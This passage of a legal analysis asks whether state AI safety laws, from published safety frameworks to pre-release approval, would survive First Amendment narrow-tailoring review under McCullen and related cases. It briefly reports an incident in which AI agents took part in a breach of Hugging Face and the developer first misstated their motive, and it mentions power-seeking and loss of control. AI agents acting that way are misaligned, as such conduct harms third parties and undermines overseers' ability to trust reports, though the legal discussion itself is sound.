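A Boston police captain had told legislators that fixed zones would "make our job so much easier." Roberts did not doubt it, but he said that a government must show that "alternative measures that burden substantially less speech would fail to achieve the government's interests." He faulted Massachusetts for not seriously using the laws it already had and for not showing that it had considered methods that worked elsewhere, but he did not require it to adopt any of the measures he listed.

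Some of the state's best evidence weakened its case. The captain had said that his officers "know all the players down there," and the attorney general had shown legislators video of conduct she thought was already illegal. Roberts saw no reason officials could not use the same evidence in court against the people responsible. A court could give the same answer to a state with extensive evidence of AI developers' misconduct if existing law already covers that misconduct.

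### How *McCullen* fits with the other cases

In *Ward*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to search for the least intrusive way to control concert noise. In *Turner II*, it added that it would not strike down a content-neutral law because some alternative was "marginally less intrusive." *McCullen* is consistent with both statements because it concerns alternatives that burden *substantially* less speech. If two rules burden speech about equally, the legislature may choose between them.

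*Turner II* also gives examples of good answers to proposed alternatives, because the Court considered the cable companies' proposals anyway. The companies proposed returning to a narrower must-carry rule, but only 14 percent of the broadcasters added under the Cable Act would have qualified for it. They suggested switches that let viewers change between cable and an antenna, but the industry's trade association had called these "not a workable solution." They also suggested antitrust suits and complaints to regulators, which the Court thought too slow and expensive for small stations.

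The Court let Congress decide how much protection broadcasters should have, so a state regulating AI could argue that it wants less risk than a milder law would leave. Taken too far, that argument would leave *McCullen* with no force, since Massachusetts also wanted more order than its existing laws had produced. *Ward* limits the argument by requiring that no substantial part of a law's burden on speech fail to advance the government's goals, as it would if a state imposed a buffer zone to reduce crowding at a clinic that has no crowds.

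The Court addressed the apparent conflict in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). TikTok had proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and its own security agreement as alternatives to the law. The Court answered that the government has latitude to design its own solution, and distinguished *McCullen* because Congress had not ignored "less restrictive approaches already proven effective." Under these cases, a state need not choose the mildest rule, but it may not pass over a much milder one without a reason to think it would fail.

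Lower courts have differed over how much work this requires. Charleston, South Carolina, required paid tour guides to pass a 200-question exam and get a license. In *Billups v. City of Charleston* (2020), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers South Carolina, struck the requirement down. City officials had testified that voluntary certification, which Baltimore and Chicago use, would be impractical. The court wanted evidence that Charleston had seriously considered that option before passing the ordinance, such as a cost-benefit analysis, a formal report or conversations with leaders of those cities.

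The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, may be less strict. *Reilly et al v. City of Harrisburg Petition for Writ* (2020) cites an earlier Third Circuit opinion as requiring a city to try alternatives or have a good reason for ruling them out. But in another *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2020), opponents of Pittsburgh's 15-foot buffer zone complained that the Third Circuit had later refused to apply *McCullen*'s standard to Pittsburgh. Both petitions are arguments by the losing parties, and the Supreme Court denied them.

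If other courts follow the Fourth Circuit, the timing of evidence will matter more for showing that a legislature considered milder rules than for showing that the danger is real. In *Turner II*, the Supreme Court relied on material that Congress had never seen to confirm the danger, but the Fourth Circuit did not let Charleston use later testimony to show that it had considered milder rules. California is in a fairly good position because its governor vetoed a stricter bill, commissioned a report on the options and signed a milder law. A state that copied California's law without discussing any alternative would have more trouble.

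### When the milder rule's failure could be the catastrophe

Massachusetts could have tested a milder rule without risking much harm. If prosecutions had not worked, some patients would have had more trouble reaching the clinic, and the legislature could have tried something else. A state that tests a milder rule against engineered pandemics might not learn that the rule is too mild until a pandemic starts. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that people would have the same chance to learn from a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

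The state might also learn little from a trial of a milder rule if nothing went wrong, because a rare disaster might not happen within a few years even if the rule is inadequate. But *McCullen* does not necessarily require a trial. Even the Fourth Circuit accepts proof that a government "tried *or considered*" milder measures and found them inadequate. A legislature can consider near misses, or evidence that a milder rule depends on information that only the company has.

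Roberts also allowed for rules against conduct that is hard to detect. He contrasted *McCullen* with *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which the Court upheld 100-foot campaign-free zones around polling places. Voter intimidation is difficult to detect, and state law generally kept the police away from the polls, so ordinary laws against intimidation were not enough. He wrote that obstruction outside a clinic is "anything but subtle." Skipping a safety test is more like voter intimidation, since outsiders may not find out until somebody misuses the model.

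A developer would object, fairly, that a state could make this argument about any hidden danger and then skip every milder rule. The state should answer by identifying what the milder rule would miss. It can also study results short of catastrophe, such as whether companies follow their published frameworks and whether outside evaluators find problems the companies overlooked.

### Four rules, from lightest to heaviest

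The table lists the main alternative a developer would propose to each of four rules and what a state should have to show in reply.

| Rule | Milder alternative | What the state should show |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Voluntary publication | Some developers publish too little, or could stop |
| Reporting incidents | Voluntary reports | Important incidents stay hidden, or companies describe them late or wrongly |
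| Outside audits | Disclosure, with penalties for false statements | Outsiders cannot tell when a company's disclosures are wrong |
| Approval before release | Disclosure, audits and court orders against particular companies | Harm could come too quickly, or be too hard to reverse, for these to work |

The obvious alternative to a law requiring AI companies to publish safety frameworks is to rely on their own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish such frameworks, but several missed the February 2025 deadline. California's legislature also found that not every major developer reported enough. Mark and Scher consider the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 "incomplete," though good enough to use as templates for a law.

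This is decent evidence that voluntary publication leaves gaps, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. The state should not need much more evidence, because the rule requires little beyond what careful companies already do. But the state should not rely entirely on the burden being light. Charleston lost after arguing that its license burdened speech too slightly for any alternative to be milder.

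**Reporting incidents.** Both sides could cite the Hugging Face breach. A developer would say it shows that companies already disclose serious incidents, because OpenAI published a technical report on it and let METR investigate. But Hugging Face had noticed the attack and told OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. If agents misbehave only on their developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it. OpenAI's first account also gave the wrong main motive for what its agents did.

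SB 53 was already in force when the breach happened, so OpenAI's conduct may not show what a company does when no law requires disclosure. The state's best evidence would be a serious incident that a developer had concealed. Without one, the state could still reasonably argue that companies have little reason to volunteer bad news, and that a short report burdens speech less than most safety rules do.

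Illinois will have to explain why it needs outside audits when California and New York do not require them, just as Massachusetts had to explain why it needed buffer zones that no other state had. Illinois has a better answer than Massachusetts did. California's law has applied for less than a year and New York's has not yet taken effect, so nobody can say that disclosure without audits is "already proven effective."

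The developer could propose SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk as a milder alternative. Illinois would reply, following the reasoning of *Burson*, that a regulator cannot punish a false statement it cannot detect. Illinois could also use METR's investigation to show the limits of voluntary outside review. OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report, which is evidence that the investigators were in a weak position, though not that there was a cover-up.

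Illinois would find it harder to dismiss another milder rule, one requiring an audit only after a serious incident or when officials have reason to doubt a company's reports. If only one developer's reports had proved unreliable, auditing every developer each year would look like drawing a zone around every clinic. Illinois would need evidence that unreliable reporting is common across the industry, or that officials would rarely have grounds for suspicion without an audit.

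### Approval before release

An approval law would bar a developer from training or releasing a model until an agency found it safe. Mark and Scher believe courts would probably uphold such a law, which they compare to the FAA's certification of aircraft. They argue that safety tests target dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or helping to make weapons, rather than a point of view. They add that courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. For example, a federal district court refused to dismiss charges of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

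Mark and Scher concede that a court might call the rule content-based, because testers judge a language model largely by its text, and training a model to pass their tests could change what it says about unrelated subjects. In that case, they would rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They expect that precedent to fit biological weapons better than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. They would also model the tests on companies' frameworks, to show that the law targets only dangers the industry recognizes. That would help show that the law is narrowly tailored, but the judge would also see that companies already test for those dangers without an approval law.

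An approval requirement also raises the problem of prior restraint, because an official decides in advance whether someone may speak. In *Ward*, the Court said that the rules it had struck down as prior restraints let officials deny the use of a forum before anyone had spoken. New York's rule let the city's sound technician turn down the volume but not forbid a concert. An agency that could block a model's release would have the power to forbid speech in advance, assuming that the release or the model's output counts as speech.

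Mark and Scher distinguish an approval requirement from a secrecy order for AI research, which would have to meet the much harder test from the Pentagon Papers case. They call the approval requirement an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They think a content-neutral scheme would not need these safeguards, but that goes slightly too far. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court still required adequate standards and effective judicial review for a content-neutral permit scheme for park events.

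The fourth safeguard is hard to reconcile with the rest of their proposal. They want developers to demonstrate safety before release, as drug and aircraft makers do, but an agency that had to justify each refusal would need evidence that the particular model was dangerous. A law could make the developer hand over test results and still leave the agency with the burden of proof in court. If the tests were inconclusive at the deadline, the agency might have to allow the release.

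*McCullen* would also require the legislature to explain why approval was necessary at all. Roberts favored injunctions because they apply to people who have already caused trouble. A developer would say that California is using that milder tool in its nuisance suit against OpenAI. The state could answer that it sued four months after the break-in, and that no court order can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This answer is much stronger for downloadable models than for those a company runs on its own computers and can withdraw. A state could therefore more easily defend an approval rule for releasing the weights of very dangerous models than one for every release.

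The developer might also propose voluntary certification, as Charleston's tour guides did. An agency could test any model whose developer asked and publish the results, so that customers could decide which models to use. Voluntary certification works reasonably well for tour guides because tourists who choose an uncertified guide mostly hurt only themselves. It would do little to protect people from a disease that someone else made with an uncertified model.
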